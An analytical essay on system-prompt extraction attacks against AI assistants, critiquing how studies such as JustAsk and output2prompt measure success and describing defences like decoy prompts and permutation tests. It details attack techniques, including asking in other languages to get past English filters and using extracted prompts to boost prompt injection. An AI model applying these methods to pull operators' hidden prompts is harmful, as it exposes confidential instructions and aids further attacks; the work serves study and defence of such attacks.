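Even a perfect match in behaviour would not identify the text. Qian and colleagues wrote two prompts for an assistant that polishes prose. One asks it to replace informal language with "advanced academic expressions" and the other asks it to use "formal, precise language". The two produced very similar replies to the same sentence about a city. In the shop, "refund up to £40" and "pass claims above £40 to staff" could produce identical decisions on every claim. A prompt with no limit could too, if the refund tool enforces one. More queries would rule out some candidate prompts but not these three.

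The prompt that best matches the target's behaviour may not be the true one. Qian and colleagues ran their prompts on a different model, Qwen-Plus, and compared the replies with those the original prompt had produced on GPT-4o. The median cosine similarity was 0.593 with no prompt, 0.622 with the original prompt and 0.637 with the clone. The clone probably scored higher because it consists of sentences the target application generated, and so preserves some of its phrasing. If a tester's copy runs on a different model from the product, choosing the candidate with the most similar replies could therefore mean rejecting the true prompt.

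### Rules that no query triggers

A reconstruction can also miss a rule completely. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a historical analyst, but to become a futuristic technologist when the user enters "CHANGE". An attacker who doesn't know the keyword will recover only the instructions for the historian.

Rules don't have to be secret to stay hidden. Suppose the shop's prompt promises a full refund, whatever the price, for pans from a recalled batch, and the rule affects 1% of customers' messages. A tester who draws messages at random from the same mix has a 99% chance of missing the rule each time. The chance that 100 independent messages all miss it is

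0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

or about 37%. For a 95% chance of meeting the rule at least once, the tester needs 1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, and so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 messages. Rarer rules take many more:

| Share of messages affected | Chance that 100 messages miss the rule | Messages needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

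A prompt usually has several such rules. If the shop's prompt has ten, each affecting a different 1% of messages, then 299 messages have only about a 60% chance of triggering all ten. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 525 messages.

These numbers are optimistic because an outside tester doesn't know what mix of messages the shop receives and will probably invent too few odd cases. The rule must also visibly change the reply. If it does so only half the time, the tester needs 598 messages instead of 299. Even after seeing a surprising refund, the tester would have to vary the pan, the price and the date to find the rule behind it.

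The methods above use far fewer distinct queries. Reverse Prompt Engineering collects five replies to the same input, which shows how the replies vary but not how the assistant responds to other inputs. output2prompt gets its 64 items from four requests that all ask the assistant to talk about itself, and an assistant may not mention a recall when it introduces itself.

Targeted questions are much more efficient when the tester can guess the subject of a rule. For example, asking about refunds just above and below a suspected limit takes two messages rather than hundreds. Prompt cloning applies the same idea to tone and workflow by asking about each element of a prompt. But this works only for rules the tester has thought of, and the tester is unlikely to guess a secret keyword.

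### What happened on longer prompts

The original tests of these methods mostly used short prompts. *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts* (2025) reports that earlier research relied mainly on academic datasets, and instead tests prompts written by real users. In the chatbot comparison by Li and colleagues, which included much longer prompts, output2prompt scored only 0.34 out of 100 on keyword matching, and PRSA scored 4.79.

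These scores come from Li and colleagues, who developed a rival method and adapted and ran the older ones themselves. For PRSA, they describe using a single request that the assistant introduce itself, then clustering the replies automatically. Yang and colleagues had instead used examples of the product doing its normal work, with a checklist for its category. Li and colleagues also don't report retraining the output2prompt model on longer prompts. If they used it as published, its guesses of about 200 tokens were too short to include most of the keywords in a 4,000-token prompt.

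PRSA's published reconstruction for the warehouse inventory bot appears to reflect the attacker's questions instead of the hidden prompt. It is an instruction to write four sections of numbered points: the bot's functions, questions for it, situations where it would help, and a comparison with a general chatbot. These are the four requests that output2prompt sends. Li and colleagues describe using a single self-introduction, but apparently they gave PRSA the replies to those requests. Any method can make this mistake, because when all the replies answer the same few questions, their common features may come from the questions or from θ. An attacker can reduce the problem by varying the questions and telling the reconstructing model what they were.

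The adaptation may explain some of the poor results, but probably not all. On six agents that operate a screen, PRSA matched no keywords and output2prompt matched keywords for only one. These agents' prompts consist largely of tool definitions, which are hard to infer from a self-description. Adding an instruction against disclosure didn't lower either method's keyword score. This is consistent with ordinary questions avoiding such defences, but the scores were already too low to fall much.

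### Using a reconstruction

In Li and colleagues' tests, even these poor reconstructions seemed to help an attacker. Their prompt injection succeeded in 13.3% of cases with no extracted prompt, 40.7% with the text from output2prompt, and 52.7% with the text from PRSA. But they also changed the injection's wording when they added a text, so some of the gain may come from the new wording or from adding any text at all. Using the same wording with an unrelated prompt would have been a better control.

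Adding a text to an injection is also different from rehearsing on a copy. A reconstruction is a good stand-in for rehearsal if the attack depends on behaviour that the tester has observed in the live product and reproduced in the copy. In the shop, the attack might rely on how the assistant asks for an order number or reacts to a claim above £40. The copy also needs the right model and working tools.

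A reconstruction represents the real prompt poorly if the attack depends on an exception, a prohibition or a tool call that customers never see. Methods that learn from normal conversations will probably recover few prohibitions, because normal customers rarely run into them. An attack is therefore likely to look more successful on the reconstruction than it would be on the real system. It helps to test the attack on several reconstructions that all fit the observed replies. If it works on only one of them, its success probably depends on a detail that the method invented.

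On its own, a reconstructed prompt supports only the claim that it reproduces the target's behaviour. Claims about the hidden prompt's text need other evidence, such as a statistical test of a candidate text.

Even this claim needs queries that played no part in building the copy. Suppose the tester has 200 questions for the shop. Before starting, they set aside 80, including every question on some subjects, such as gift cards and late deliveries. They build and edit the copy with the other 120. Then they put the 80 questions to the live assistant and the copy, three times each, and also to the same model with a prompt written from the shop's public pages. For functional similarity, the result is the share of the gap that the reconstruction closed:

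share closed = (copy − public-page prompt) / (live assistant with itself − public-page prompt)

For example, the live assistant's replies might have an average similarity of 0.90 to each other, 0.82 to the copy's replies, and 0.78 to replies from the public-page prompt. The reconstruction would then have closed a third of the gap between 0.78 and 0.90. A tester who reported only the 0.82 would make the copy sound much better.

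The tester should count matching decisions as well, because two replies can be nearly identical except that one grants the refund. If the copy and the live assistant agree on all 80 decisions, they might still disagree on up to about 4% of similar questions (3 / 80), so the copy could be missing a rule that affects 1% of messages. If the tester edits the copy after seeing these results, the 80 questions become part of the practice set, and the tester will need new ones for the next test.

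## Judging an extraction that cannot be compared with the original

An outsider can also ask the shop's assistant for its instructions directly, and may receive a text that looks exactly like a system prompt. The outsider has no original to compare it with, and can only ask again, in different words and in new conversations, to see whether the answers agree. Researchers call this agreement consistency, and rely on it because a model that makes up a prompt should make up a different one each time.

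### Predicting success from agreement

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier based on this idea in 2023. They wrote five requests for the prompt by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Sending all 105 requests to one target cost less than a dollar on GPT-4. Each request started a new conversation, so the target could not copy its earlier answers.

The attacker ends up with extractions e₁ to e₁₀₅. A small language model called DeBERTa reads one of them, followed by the others in random order, and predicts the share of the true prompt's tokens that the first one contains. If f is this prediction and π a random order, the final estimate is an average over orders (eight of them in practice):

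P(eᵢ) = mean over π of f(eᵢ | π(the other extractions))

The attacker takes the extraction with the highest P as the guess, and treats P as the probability that it is right. The classifier requires true prompts only for training. The team trained it on 16,000 examples, but these came from only 400 prompts, with each prompt's extractions repeated in different orders.

When only guesses with P above 0.9 were accepted, more than 90% of them were right. This held on all three test collections for every model in the main comparison except Alpaca-7B, a weak early model, for which the figure was 80%.

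These numbers are less impressive than they look, because most guesses were right to begin with. An attacker who accepted every guess unread would have been approximately right 95.2% of the time on average on Llama-2-chat-70B, and 86.0% on GPT-4. Alpaca-7B is more informative because only 53.6% of the guesses on one collection were approximately right. Among the guesses the classifier accepted, this rose to about 80%. The odds of a guess being right therefore rose from 1.16:1 to 4:1, a factor of about 3.5. If the same factor applied to a product where one guess in ten is right, only about 28% of the accepted guesses would be right.

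### New models and longer prompts

The classifier's precision may not carry over to current products. Two of the three test collections had also supplied the training prompts. The classifier did well on the third, the role prompts, which is some evidence that it works on unfamiliar prompts. But the role prompts are short, like the others. A target prompt of 4,000 tokens, extracted 105 times, would produce 420,000 tokens of input, far more than a model of this kind can process at once.

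Agreement among replies is also weaker evidence of a complete extraction when the prompt is long. Suppose all 105 replies recite the first 1,000 tokens of a 4,000-token prompt and then stop. They agree perfectly, but comparing them would not reveal that the rest is missing. Such truncation is much less likely with a two-sentence prompt.

Newer models may also fail differently. Zhang and colleagues print one failure in which GPT-4 replied that it had no text to analyse and asked for some, which is easy to tell from a system prompt. A current model that declines to reveal its prompt may instead give a fluent account of its general principles, and give much the same account every time. A classifier trained on the older failures has few such replies in its training data.

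Of the 105 requests, 100 are paraphrases of the other five, so they do not provide independent evidence. One of the successful GPT-4 guesses contained two lines of the attacker's own message as well as the true prompt. Similar requests can therefore produce similar replies even when the hidden prompt contributes nothing.

An attacker could deal with much of this by retraining the classifier on known prompts of the right length, using the current model. The training set would also need runs in which the model had no prompt, labelled as failures.

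### Agreement across languages

Zhang and colleagues asked live products for their prompts in several languages and translated the replies back into English. This got around filters that look for English text. Bing Chat revealed its prompt when asked in Japanese, although the same request in English failed. If the translations agreed, the team was "somewhat confident" in the result.

The team could check its extraction from Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic's Amanda Askell had posted a version of the Claude 3 prompt about a week earlier. The extraction was close to the posted version, but three sentences were missing in every language, and one sentence was new. The team suggests that Anthropic had updated the prompt in the meantime. That is plausible, especially given the new sentence, which says that Claude can't open links. But the three missing sentences all concern contested opinions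 and stereotypes, so the model might instead have skipped sensitive passages each time. Sonnet's prompt may also have differed from the posted one from the start. Agreement between languages is consistent with all three explanations.

The extractions from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, are weaker evidence. The German, Spanish, French and Dutch versions all describe a large language model from Google that is still in development and can write, translate and answer questions, but the details vary. The German version mentions current events and science, the French one mentions answering even strange questions, and the Dutch one mentions supporting answers with sources. Some are in the first person and others in the third. Zhang and colleagues count these extractions as consistent, but Bard might have described itself this way without any prompt. The extraction from Bing Chat names two tools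 and their parameters, which a model is much less likely to produce without a prompt.

### Forty-one models, forty-one successes

Zheng and colleagues made consistency the test of success for a much larger attack in 2026. Their method, JustAsk, uses a coding agent as the attacker. The agent can choose from 14 single-message techniques, such as claiming authority or asking the model to reflect on itself, and 14 techniques that spread the request over several messages. After each attempt it picks the technique s with the highest value of

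UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + √2 · √(ln N / nₛ)

where r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ the number of times the agent has tried it, and N the total number of attempts. The second term favours techniques with few trials. After ten attempts, a technique that worked in two of four trials has a value of 1.57, while one that failed in its only trial has 2.15, so the agent gives the second one another chance. It gets at most 20 attempts per model.

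The consistency score is the average of two cosine similarities. Self-consistency compares two extractions obtained with the same technique, and cross-consistency compares extractions obtained with different techniques. For GPT-5.2-Codex these were 0.846 and 0.809, which gives 0.828. A score of at least 0.7 counts as a successful extraction, and by this standard the attack succeeded on all 41 models. A stricter threshold gives a different headline:

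| Threshold | Models that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 41 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 37 | 90.2% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 19 | 46.3% |

The lowest score, 0.715 for ByteDance's UI-TARS, was just above the chosen threshold. Zheng and colleagues say they chose the threshold by looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts, but for most of the 41 models they had no true prompt to show which attempts had succeeded. The agent can also retry after a failed extraction and stops as soon as one passes, which raises the pass rate. This probably made only a small difference, since about 85% of the models passed on the first attempt.

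### What the consistent texts contained

Zheng and colleagues sorted the extractions by quality. Only Grok (2% of the models) reproduced actual prompt text. Another 29% gave detailed rules, and 68% gave a basic identity and general guidelines, which the researchers call weak semantic recoveries. When five further texts from Claude Code are included, 96% of the extractions mention avoiding harm, 91% being helpful and 89% being honest. The researchers conclude that nearly all companies put these principles into their prompts. But developers also train models on them, so a model asked for its guidelines may well list these principles even if no prompt mentions them.

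A high similarity score can mean little. In an example from the paper's appendix, two techniques applied to an unnamed model produce texts with a similarity of 0.891, which the paper treats as a successful extraction with high confidence. Both texts say that a certain company made the model, that it tries to be helpful, safe and honest, and that it refuses harmful requests, which almost any commercial assistant could have said.

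Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. An operator has no obvious reason to tell its model to say that a competitor made it, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training on other models' outputs. When they repeated the extraction with other techniques, six of the eleven models never named the right developer. Three gave the right name when told which service they were running on.

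The consistency score did not flag these models. Arcee's Trinity Mini, which named both OpenAI and DeepSeek, scored 0.876, slightly above Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.874. Mistral Large, which named Anthropic, scored 0.859, so both would have passed a threshold of 0.85. A wrong name shows that at least some of the extracted text came from somewhere other than the prompt, though the rest may still be accurate.

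The extraction from GPT-5.2-Codex raises another doubt because the model supplied the text as a fictional example, after the agent asked for a complete template in the last few of its 11 messages. Zheng and colleagues believe the example mirrors the structure of the real prompt. It may, but a model writing a typical system prompt on request would have produced something similar, and could have done so repeatedly.

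### Whether there was a prompt to extract

All 41 models were available through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers a common interface to models from many companies. Customers normally supply the system prompt on such an interface, and Zheng and colleagues do not say that the 23 open-weight models or the six community fine-tunes had a hidden one. The host may have added instructions, and some open models come with a short default prompt, but they identify neither for these targets. It is therefore unclear what the attack was supposed to recover from 29 of the 41 models.

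The paper also reports no control test on models without a system prompt. Its tests of defences include a level called "none", but the models at that level still had a system prompt and lacked only an instruction to protect it.

The published scores allow a rough comparison all the same. Averaged by the paper's own categories, they are:

| Targets | Number | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's agents | 5 | 0.93 |
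| Closed models | 12 | 0.845 |
| Open-weight models | 23 | 0.822 |
| Community fine-tunes | 6 | 0.856 |

If high consistency were a sign of a hidden prompt, the fine-tunes should score lower than the closed models, because they are less likely to have one. They scored slightly higher. The models differ in many other ways, so this is no substitute for a controlled test. Claude Code, which certainly has detailed prompts, did score higher than any of the three groups, so very high consistency may carry some information. (One of the 41 models, Kimi K2 Thinking, reached 0.930 as well.)

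The missing control would be easy to run on the open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one, leave the system prompt empty, remove any default text, and run the attack again. If the consistency score stays at about 0.82, the original score was not evidence of a hidden prompt.

### The checks against real prompts

In a few cases, Zheng and colleagues could compare their extraction with a published or decompiled prompt. Their extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI had published, and included its tags and subscription details. Their extraction from one of Claude Code's subagents had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled prompt. The extraction from another subagent matched the decompiled text down to the four steps of its planning process. A model is unlikely to guess such details, so these cases are good evidence that the attack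 can recover real prompts.

The Grok and Claude Code cases are weaker evidence that consistency can distinguish a real prompt from an invented one. Both models revealed their instructions readily, and only Grok quoted its prompt. The 28 weak recoveries are a different kind of text, and nobody checked any of them against a hidden original. Grok's training data may also have included its published prompt.

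As one further check on the full set, the researchers say that 91% of the extractions contain explicit priority statements, as a published framework for ranking instructions would predict. This figure doesn't fit the paper's table of all 41 models, which marks a priority hierarchy only for the closed models. Even if the figure were right, the models could have learned about the framework from its publication.

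The controlled runs look more convincing at first. Zheng and colleagues gave four models known prompts and measured both consistency and similarity to the true text as each conversation went on:

| Model | Early: consistency / similarity | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.70 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
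| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.90 / 0.89 |

The reported correlation is 0.94. The 12 pairs in the table give about 0.985, so the published figure presumably includes other data. Part of the correlation comes from the length of the conversation, because both numbers rise as the model reveals more. The middle column also shows that Claude Opus 4.5 passed the 0.7 threshold with a text whose similarity to the true prompt was only 0.58, which may not be far above the chance floor for system prompts.

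A more serious problem is that the known prompts, according to the paper's appendix, contain the identity and guidelines that the team had extracted from the same models in the earlier attack. The sample prompt gives the model's name and maker, asks it to be helpful, safe and honest, and lists topics to refuse. Each model therefore received a version of its own self-description as its system prompt. If it ignored the prompt and described itself from training, the result would still resemble the "true" text. The experiment therefore can't distinguish successful extraction from stable self-description, which is what it was meant to do.

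The first version of the paper concluded that consistency distinguishes genuine prompts from fabricated replies. In the June 2026 revision, the authors concede that consistency shows only repeatability.

### A no-prompt case with numbers

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024), a study of a defence, provides the kind of baseline that JustAsk lacks by measuring how an attack scores when there is nothing to leak. It ran attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, once with the prompts of 79 real custom GPTs and once with no prompt, and compared the results with the real prompts each time. In the table, token F1 measures shared words regardless of order, and all scores are out of 100.

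| Measure | Asking for the prompt: installed / none | Reconstructing it from ordinary replies: installed / none |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 91.0 / 73.2 | 90.9 / 83.0 |
| BLEU | 31.0 / 0.3 | 5.4 / 1.9 |
| Token F1 | 56.3 / 12.6 | 33.6 / 22.0 |

Even when the model had no system prompt, output2prompt's reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 83.0 to prompts that were never used in the conversation. A researcher who saw only that number might well have reported a success. Word overlap distinguished runs with the prompt from runs without it much better when the attack asked for the text directly, because a model without the prompt can't reproduce its wording.

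These similarities show how high a cosine can be when there is no prompt to extract. They don't show how consistent the no-prompt extractions were with each other. The model is also small and old, and an outsider cannot calculate these similarities because they require the true prompt.

### Decoys that repeat perfectly

PromptKeeper itself creates a further difficulty for anyone who relies on agreement. It generates a reply with the real system prompt as usual, then tests whether the reply leaks anything about that prompt. The test uses the average log-probability of the reply's n tokens:

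M(r) = (1/n) Σₗ log P(rₗ | θ, x, r₁, …, rₗ₋₁)

The operator first measures how M is distributed for replies generated with the prompt and for replies generated without it. If a new reply's M is more typical of replies generated with the prompt, PromptKeeper discards the reply and generates another with a dummy prompt. To make the dummy prompt, Jiang and colleagues had the model draft a generic system prompt, then paraphrased it by hand until it was as long as the real one.

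Someone who asks for the prompt may therefore receive the dummy prompt, which differs from a real system prompt only in that it doesn't control the product. If the dummy stays fixed, the answers should agree closely across phrasings, techniques and languages, so a consistency test would probably not catch the defence. Jiang and colleagues designed the defence to hide the prompt, and its effect on consistency scores is an inference from how it works.

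The method of Zhang and colleagues could even select the dummy over the real prompt. In the main tests, PromptKeeper was set to let 5% of leaking replies through. If all 105 requests made the model leak and the test worked as intended, about five extractions would show the real prompt and about 100 the dummy. A classifier based on agreement between extractions would select the dummy and discard the five real ones as outliers.

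An attacker can more easily confirm a guess about the prompt when the defence simply refuses to answer. Jiang and colleagues tested this on an email-writing assistant whose prompt set a 100-word limit. The attacker had the model repeat sentences with different limits, from 20 to 200. The system blocked only the sentences with numbers close to 100, which confirmed the limit. When PromptKeeper regenerated the replies with a dummy prompt, the model repeated every sentence and this signal disappeared.

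Like LeakGauge, PromptKeeper needs token probabilities, so many operators that rent a closed model can't use it. Jiang and colleagues tested it on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. An outsider usually can't tell whether a product uses something like it.

### Three controls

A tester who has extracted a text from the kitchenware shop can check how well agreement between extractions indicates accuracy by running the same procedure on a system whose prompt is known. The requests, number of attempts, stopping rule and scoring method must all be the same.

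For the no-prompt control, the tester runs the attack on the shop's model with an empty system prompt. Suppose the extractions from the shop have an average consistency of 0.84, and those from the bare model have 0.81. The shop's score is then almost no evidence of a hidden prompt. The tester should next compare the contents and cross out everything in the shop's text that also appears in the control, such as courtesy, honesty and refusing dangerous requests. If a refund limit of £40 and the name of a refund tool remain, and different requests in separate conversations keep producing them, those details are much better evidence than the consistency score.

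The control with an empty system prompt also detects memorised text, such as the document about Claude's character, because the model can produce that text without being given it.

To run the control, the tester must know which model the shop uses. Zhang and colleagues identified a service's model by running the extracted prompt on six candidates and picking the one whose replies were most similar to the service's. This was right for 71.7% of 60 test services, compared with about 17% for guessing. But the method relies on the extracted prompt, so it may go wrong if that prompt is false. It also needs the right model to be among the candidates. If several models remain possible, the tester can run the control on all of them. The control may still include a provider's base prompt, but it contains nothing the shop wrote.

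A known-prompt control tests whether the procedure can find a prompt that exists. The synthetic shop prompts described earlier would work as controls, but they need planted markers, or the test will repeat the mistake in JustAsk's controlled runs. The procedure's sensitivity is the share of known prompts that it recovers and accepts. If that share is low, a failure on the real shop also means little.

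In a false-prompt control, the tester builds a copy of the assistant that follows one prompt but reveals another when asked, as PromptKeeper might. The evaluation procedure should reject this decoy. A procedure that checks only for consistency will probably accept it, and the tester then has to report that the method can't rule out a decoy. Comparing the extracted text with the product's behaviour may help, though a mismatch could also come from a rule in the software.

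### How much a false-positive rate matters

The controls supply the numbers needed to judge an accepted extraction. The false-positive rate is the share of false extractions that the procedure accepts as genuine. The prior is the probability that an extraction is genuine before the check. Then

share of accepted extractions that are genuine = (prior × sensitivity) / (prior × sensitivity + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

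Take 200 extractions, of which 100 are genuine. With a sensitivity of 95%, the check accepts 95 of the genuine ones. If its false-positive rate is 40%, it also accepts 40 false ones, and 95 out of 135, or 70%, are genuine. If the rate is 5%, it accepts five false ones, and 95% are genuine. The prior matters as much:

| Genuine before the check | Genuine among those accepted, 40% false-positive rate | The same, 5% false-positive rate |
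|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 50% | 70% | 95% |
| 10% | 21% | 68% |

The old models that Zhang and colleagues attacked mostly belong near the top row, where even a poor check looks accurate. A well-defended product may belong in the bottom row. JustAsk's false-positive rate is unknown. If models with no prompt pass the 0.7 threshold as often as models with one, passing it does not change the odds.

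Raising the threshold lowers both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and without a control nobody can tell which falls faster. At a threshold of 0.85, JustAsk would reject the extraction from GPT-5.2-Codex but still accept the one from Trinity Mini, even though Trinity Mini had named the wrong developer.

Testers need a fair number of control runs to show that the false-positive rate is low. If the procedure accepts none of 20 no-prompt extractions, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With even prior odds, as few as 87% of the accepted extractions might be genuine. To bring the upper limit down to 5%, testers need 59 runs without a false acceptance.

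Those runs should cover several models if the result is meant to apply to products in general, because some models may describe themselves in the same words every time while others vary. An average rate of 40% could hide a model that always passes without a prompt. For the shop, only the rate on its own model matters. If that model passes in 18 of 20 runs with an empty system prompt, the tester should disregard the consistency score for that model.

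## Confirming a candidate prompt

Suppose the tester has settled on one text of 1,640 tokens as the likely prompt of the kitchenware shop's assistant. The strongest confirmation would come from the shop, which can read the true prompt, and the next strongest from a copy that the shop has published or shipped with its software. Without either, the tester can only check whether the live assistant behaves as expected from the text, since further extractions won't show whether the text is right.

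### Asking the operator

On 9 February 2023, Willison (2023) quoted a set of rules that Kevin Liu had extracted from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. They included the chatbot's internal name, Sydney, an instruction not to disclose that name, and a statement that the rules were "confidential and permanent". According to BGR, a technology news site, Microsoft's director of communications confirmed that the rules were real and called them "part of an evolving list of controls". She also said that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat project.

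This showed that the model had not invented the rules, but not that Liu's text was complete or correct word for word. The list was evolving, so it may also have changed before Microsoft commented on it. A tester should ask the operator a precise question. The document about Claude's character that Anthropic confirmed, for example, was authentic but came from training, so a yes to "is this real?" would not have shown that it was a system prompt.

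An operator that doesn't want to discuss its prompt could score the candidate privately. Suppose the shop's prompt has 40 rules and the candidate has 35, 31 of them right. The shop could report that the tester found 31 of the 40 and got four wrong, without identifying them. It should score only one version, because if the tester could submit a second with the refund limit changed from £40 to £45, a drop from 31 to 30 would show that £40 was right. Before sending the text, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the text) to prove later that nobody edited it after the shop replied. No operator seems to have published such a score.

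### Markers planted beforehand

Planted markers, such as the access codes in the *Tensor Trust* game, can confirm a leak only of the marked passage.

*PromptCOS* (2025) describes a way for a prompt's owner to mark it by adding a few tokens that make the model produce a repeating pattern in response to certain queries. The owner can send one of these queries to a model suspected of using a copy of the prompt and look for the pattern in the reply, without needing token probabilities. The method also adjusts important words in the original prompt so that the copy works much worse if a thief deletes the added tokens.

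With such a marker, the shop could check the tester's text by running that text on a model. If the pattern appeared, at least the marked part of the text would almost certainly have come from the shop. If it didn't, the text might still be accurate, because a paraphrased extraction would probably lose the added tokens. The method is still experimental, and no operator appears to have publicly confirmed an extraction from a live product this way.

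### Published and installed copies

Anyone can compare a candidate with a published prompt, as Zheng and colleagues did for Grok, but the two texts may come from different dates. Zhang and colleagues' check on Claude 3 Sonnet was inconclusive for this reason.

The published prompt may also differ from the one in use. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025) wanted to include one such prompt in their experiments for *Don't Change My View*, but it was not public.

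Some prompts are part of software that users install. Zheng and colleagues, who checked their Claude Code extraction against decompiled text, also attacked two open-source programming assistants whose prompts are public in the source code. Their extraction had a similarity of 0.872 to the true prompt for Gemini CLI and only 0.671 for Codex CLI. They also report scores of 0.62 to 0.68 for three closed assistants, but in describing the test they don't explain where those true prompts came from.

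Even a prompt found in installed software may be incomplete. The program may fill in parts of it at run time, and the operator's server may add text before the prompt reaches the model.

### Comparing answers by permutation

If the shop won't help and no official copy exists, the tester can install the candidate on a rented model and compare its answers with the live assistant's. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2025) proposed a statistical test for such comparisons in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*. They had in mind an operator who suspects another company of using its prompt, but the calculation is the same. As Kröger and Barkett describe it, the test, called Prompt Detective, works as follows:

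1. Put n questions to both systems and collect k answers to each question from each system.
2. Compute an embedding of every answer, average the embeddings for each system, and take the cosine of the two averages, s_obs.
3. For each question, mix the 2k answers, deal them at random into two groups of k, and compute the cosine again. Repeat this many times.
4. Calculate p, the share of these shuffles in which the cosine is no higher than s_obs.

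If the two systems behave identically, it makes no difference which one an answer came from, so s_obs should be typical of the cosines from the shuffles. If p is below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05, the evaluator concludes that the prompts differ. Otherwise the result is "insufficient evidence".

For a small example, take a single question, a £45 claim for a broken kettle, and ten answers from each system. The live assistant passes the claim to staff nine times and asks for a photo once. The copy passes it on three times and asks for a photo seven times. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but here two are enough: (1, 0) for passing the claim on and (0, 1) for asking for a photo. The averages are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), and

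s_obs = (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) / (0.906 × 0.762) ≈ 0.49

There are 184,756 ways to deal 20 answers into two groups of ten. The cosine is this low only if one group gets at least nine of the 12 answers that pass the claim on, which happens in 3,652 of the deals. So

p = 3,652 / 184,756 ≈ 0.020

and the test concludes that the systems differ. With more questions there are too many deals to count, so a program samples perhaps 1,000 of them. If none has a cosine as low as s_obs, the tester should report p as 1/1,001, since a sample can't show that the true value is zero.

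If the copy had passed the claim on four times instead of three, p would be 10,582 / 184,756, or about 0.057, and the verdict would be "insufficient evidence", even though the live assistant would still have passed the claim on 90% of the time and the copy only 40%.

### Results on altered prompts

Kröger and Barkett used the test to detect changes to a model's system prompt. In some trials they added a religious or political slant to the prompt, and in others they left it unchanged:

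| Change to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious identity added to a short prompt | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| The same | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| The same | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory added to a short prompt | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| The same | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| The same | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
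| Conservative Christian view added to Grok 4's published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Grok 4's prompt is the only long, real one here, but all 37 detections are of the same alteration. Kröger and Barkett also had GPT-4o write questions that would bring out a person's religious or political views, which suited the changes they were testing. The results don't show that the test would detect a different refund limit if the questions were about kitchenware.

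The test can distinguish nearly identical prompts. Kröger and Barkett report that Levin and colleagues detected differences caused only by typing errors in the system prompt. This sensitivity makes the test too strict for most extractions. A candidate that contains every rule of the shop's prompt but misspells a word might fail, and almost any imperfect copy will fail given enough answers. The tester therefore can't tell from a low p whether the candidate is nearly right or completely wrong.

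### Why finding no difference proves little

The test may also miss a real difference. A test's power is the share of real differences it detects. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measured the power of a similar test in *Model Equality Testing*, using it to detect changes to a model, such as storing its weights less precisely. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%, so the test typically missed a real change nearly a quarter of the time. The power to detect a changed system prompt could be higher or lower, depending on the questions.

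The tester can measure the test's power for particular rules. One copy of the assistant gets the candidate and another gets the same text with the limit changed to £400. The tester runs the test on them 20 times, with the same questions and number of answers as in the real comparison. If the test detects the difference 18 times, its power for this change is about 90%. A failure to distinguish the candidate from the live assistant is then decent evidence that the limit is right, but it is not evidence about the recalled pans if none of the questions mention them.

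Prompts worded differently from the original can also score highly. When Chen and colleagues ran the original and a paraphrased clone on the same model, the clone scored higher than an unrelated prompt in 87.6% of random comparisons (an AUC of 0.876). In a separate test on Claude, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite the prompts completely, and the AUC was still at least 0.889 on all six question sets. This helps catch a thief who has paraphrased a prompt, but a high score doesn't show that a candidate matches the original word for word.

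Chen and colleagues' rule for identifying clones also needs a stricter threshold. They ask 25 questions and call the suspect prompt a clone if it is closer to the original than the unrelated prompt is on more than half of them. By their calculation, this detects over 99.9% of clones. But if the suspect is itself unrelated, they expect the two prompts to be about equally close to the original on average. If each is closer equally often, the rule will wrongly label the suspect a clone about half the time. Requiring at least 18 of the 25 questions would cut false alarms to about 2%, but it would also lower the detection rate to about 85%, assuming independent questions and their average success rate of 78.6% per question.

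### The unknown model

The answers will also differ if the shop and the tester's copy run on different models, even if the candidate prompt is exactly right. In Chen and colleagues' tests across different models, the average AUC fell to 0.725. It ranged from 0.845 when the suspected copy ran on Claude to 0.665 when it ran on Qwen.

Zhang and colleagues' method of identifying the model was wrong for 17 of the 60 test services, an accuracy of 71.7%. In those cases, a tester would have tried the candidate prompt on the wrong model and might have rejected a correct text. With so few services, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 59% to 81%. The method also uses the candidate to choose the model, so the tester needs new answers to confirm the candidate, because reusing the same ones would be circular.

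Other ways of identifying the model also have problems. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) recognises models by how often they give particular one-word answers, such as when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, but it relies on a fixed system prompt that the tester supplies. On the shop's site, the hidden prompt would come first and might change the answers or make the assistant refuse to answer. Asking the model who made it is also unreliable, as the wrong names in the JustAsk study showed.

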